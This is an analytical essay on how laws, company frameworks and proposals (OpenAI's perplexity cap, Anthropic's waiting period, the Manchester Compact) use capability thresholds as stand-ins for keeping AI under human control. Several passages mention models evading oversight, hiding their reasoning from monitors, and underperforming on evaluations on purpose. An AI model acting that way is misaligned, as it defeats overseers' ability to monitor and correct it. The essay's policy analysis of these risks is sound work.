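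The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would give people more time to notice a problem and respond. Other rules mostly concern how capable a model is. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to have replaced the best human AI researchers by then.

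Federal policy currently rests mainly on a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies reached on 29 September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord provides for four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

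At the same time, Trump issued an executive order to rebrand AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Under the order, a federal agency's chatbot for passport queries may be called "super intelligence", though it would fall far short of Bostrom's definition. Readers of American official documents from after September 2026 therefore have to check which meaning the writer intends.

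### Company thresholds

AI companies set most of their own thresholds by ability, above all the ability to do AI research.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds that bear on control. In the February 2026 version, one concerns AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. AI research is the main example. The 2025 version quantified "dramatic" acceleration as two years of growth in effective training compute, at the average rate for 2018 to 2024, happening in one year. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year, so compute would have to grow roughly a thousandfold in a year.

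The other threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately good at acting alone and concealing what they do. This comes closer to measuring control than a test of ability alone, because reliance and access depend on how people use a model. A company could cross the threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one access to more sensitive assets.

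Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to hold back a model that crossed a threshold until the required safeguards were ready. The 2026 version relies more on published risk reports, in which the company argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already passed an early warning threshold for automated research, and work continued.

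Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets two levels for AI research, one based on a model's effect and the other on its ability. A model reaches the first if people have used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The framework also sets two levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the lower one if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches the higher one if Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

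The higher level is unusual because it depends on how well people can monitor the model as well as on what the model can do. With better monitoring, a model would have to be more capable to reach this level, while a model that hid its reasoning could reach it with less capability. The level is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide when a danger has been "ruled out".

Meta based its 2025 framework on catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and assessed whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. The framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, added loss of control in 2026. When Meta released its Muse Spark model that April, it reported that the model had neither the autonomous capability nor the hazardous tendencies that Meta's threat scenarios required. Including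 tendencies brings Meta's test closer to the Safety Report's three conditions for an active loss of control, but evidence about tendencies is the easiest for a model to distort.

None of these policies uses "transformative AI" as a threshold. The term appears in Anthropic's mission, which is to ensure that "the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". The wording assumes that the transformation will happen and implies that it can happen safely, so that transformative AI does not by definition mean losing control. The mission creates no enforceable duty, but Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation has legal force, and it refers to "advanced AI".

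### A limit based on perplexity

In September 2026, Amodei called on companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, but he had no ready measure of pace. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Two months later, Pachocki proposed a numerical measure of pace in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

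Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Two models reading the same four tokens might compare like this:

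| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50% | 25% | 80% | 10% | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| Stronger model | 60% | 50% | 90% | 30% | 0.63 | 1.9 |

The weaker model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens, and the stronger model as if it were choosing between two. Researchers measure this uncertainty after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

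OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, a small change for such a large difference in ability. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

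Pachocki suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which companies would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, broadened the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this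 a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Perplexity, however, does not compare models with people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people at predicting the next token, and even small language models did better. By that comparison, AI surpassed people years ago, when it could barely hold a conversation. To turn "not too far beyond people" into a value of the loss, someone would first have to use other tests to find out what models can do at each value, and then decide how much capability to allow.

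### Kaplan's reply and other objections

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, are detached from the evaluations that people act on, and leave out advances made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of any text is unpredictable however intelligent the reader.

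Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company measures it on different code, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic may not be equivalent to 0.8 at OpenAI. Loss also fails to reflect much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index, according to The Rupture Brief. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a later model, o3, has roughly the same loss and scores 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

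Kaplan's more worrying point is that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Employees who spoke to Mills in November had a similar concern about training by trial and error. A limit meant to keep AI under control could therefore push companies toward models that are harder to control at the same level of ability.

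Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap that froze perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have permitted most of the progress that turned chatbots into agents. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated that models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the leading open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The estimate uses only models whose weights anyone can download, and Ivanov calls it far from given that the result holds for the largest companies. If it did, a cap could provide useful extra time but not stop progress. It could at most roughly halve the speed, so what now takes a year would take no more than about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34 months for that upper limit.

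Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model trained never to produce the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to some tokens that do occur, and the logarithm of zero has no finite value. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Companies would also keep discovering better training methods while the cap was in place, and could use them all at once if it were lifted.

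Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. They think that egregious cheating would probably come to light, that an outside body could build a shared test set fairly easily, and that companies could add limits on other kinds of progress later. Their case is persuasive if the alternative is no limit at all, but less so if companies treat the perplexity limit as enough, since Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models could already become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Pachocki's post also does not specify who would check that companies comply.

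### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's statement, sets out five principles for American law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed. He does not want compliance to shield companies from liability, as Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

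Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation, and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic therefore delayed because its safeguards fell short of the standard it wanted, not because of a new ability or a failure of control. Comparing safeguards with a standard is closer to a test of control than most of the written thresholds are, but Anthropic set the standard itself and will judge when it has met it.

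Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project modelled its effect and found that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both assessments can be right, because a delay can set a company back in the race while having little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they already have, and many of their discoveries will go into the postponed model when training starts.

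A second measure may have a larger effect. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effects of such a wait on the two milestones that the AI Futures Project forecasts. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

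| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (for 60–90 days) | 126 days later |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the waits add up over several generations of models. It stays modest because researchers use the previous model during each wait, and that model is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the same model of how AI research speeds up, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. They also assume that companies apply the wait throughout, but Anthropic has promised its 14-day wait only as an experiment.

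The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow down to 85. Lifland is more appreciative, partly because the wait gives a company practice at slowing down, but would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The two also disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risk very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China.

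### Britain and the Manchester Compact

On the same day, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech that the British Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He warned that AI might be close to a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

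Burnham draws the line at control itself, which avoids the problems of finding a substitute measure but leaves open what would count as crossing it. British and Chinese ministers could both sign a promise that humans will stay in control, yet disagree about whether an official who approves 400 AI decisions an hour is in control of them. Commitments to disclosure and independent checks are easier to verify and may prove the more useful half of the compact. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, so companies in Britain face no new duty yet.

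### Ability as a stand-in for control

| Rule or policy | Entry test | Main trigger | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 10²⁵ calculations | Capability tiers; reports of serious incidents | Ability, then harm or failure |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ calculations; revenue for some duties | Death, injury or dangerous deception | Mostly effect |
| Illinois's SB 315 audits | Large frontier developers | The calendar, from 2028 | None |
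| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier AI | Growth of capabilities | Rate of change in ability |
| Anthropic's policy | Its own models | Automated research; reliance, access and stealth | Ability, partly use |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Its own models | Automated research; ability to evade oversight | Ability, partly control |
| Meta's framework | Its own models | Capability and tendencies in threat scenarios | Ability and propensity |
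| OpenAI's proposal | Companies that agree | Perplexity | Ability |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | Countries that agree | Human control | Control, not yet defined |

Rule-makers have good reasons for drawing the line at ability. A company can test what a model is able to do before anyone gets hurt, and without having to determine the model's goals. A law that applied only after an actual loss of control, in the Safety Report's sense, would come too late. Perplexity has another advantage over most tests, because a model that has only learned to predict text is unlikely to recognise an evaluation and underperform on purpose, as models with further training sometimes do.

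But ability is only one of the three conditions for an active loss of control, along with a model's propensities and opportunities. Suppose two companies each have a model with a loss of 0.75. One runs it offline, logs everything it does and can stop it in seconds, while the other has given its model access to the company's bank account. Any limit on loss would treat them the same, stopping both at 0.76 and neither at 0.70. Compute thresholds are even less direct, because they use the size of a training run as a proxy for ability. As algorithms improve each year, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ calculations lets through more capable models.

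Pachocki does try to link ability to control. Companies would stop at a certain perplexity score and go on once monitoring had improved enough. They can compute perplexity to several decimal places, but the milestone for monitoring is still undefined. Until someone specifies it, a company under commercial pressure could declare almost any improvement good enough.

Ability thresholds do little about a passive loss of control. A benefits office can become unable to work without AI that is mediocre by the standards of 2026, and none of the tests above would require anyone to report it. A threshold for that danger would have to measure dependence, for instance by testing whether an agency could still pay claimants for a month with its AI switched off. Banks and hospitals already run similar drills for power cuts. Anthropic's threshold for systems that people rely on heavily comes closest, but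 it concerns sabotage by the AI rather than lost skills among the staff.

"Transformative" would work badly as a legal trigger. Whether AI has changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did is a question for historians and statisticians, and a court could not answer it about a newly released model. A legal duty that depended on growth figures might begin years after people needed it. Lawmakers could instead use the potential to transform, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do, but they would then have to test what a model can do, so the trigger would again be ability.
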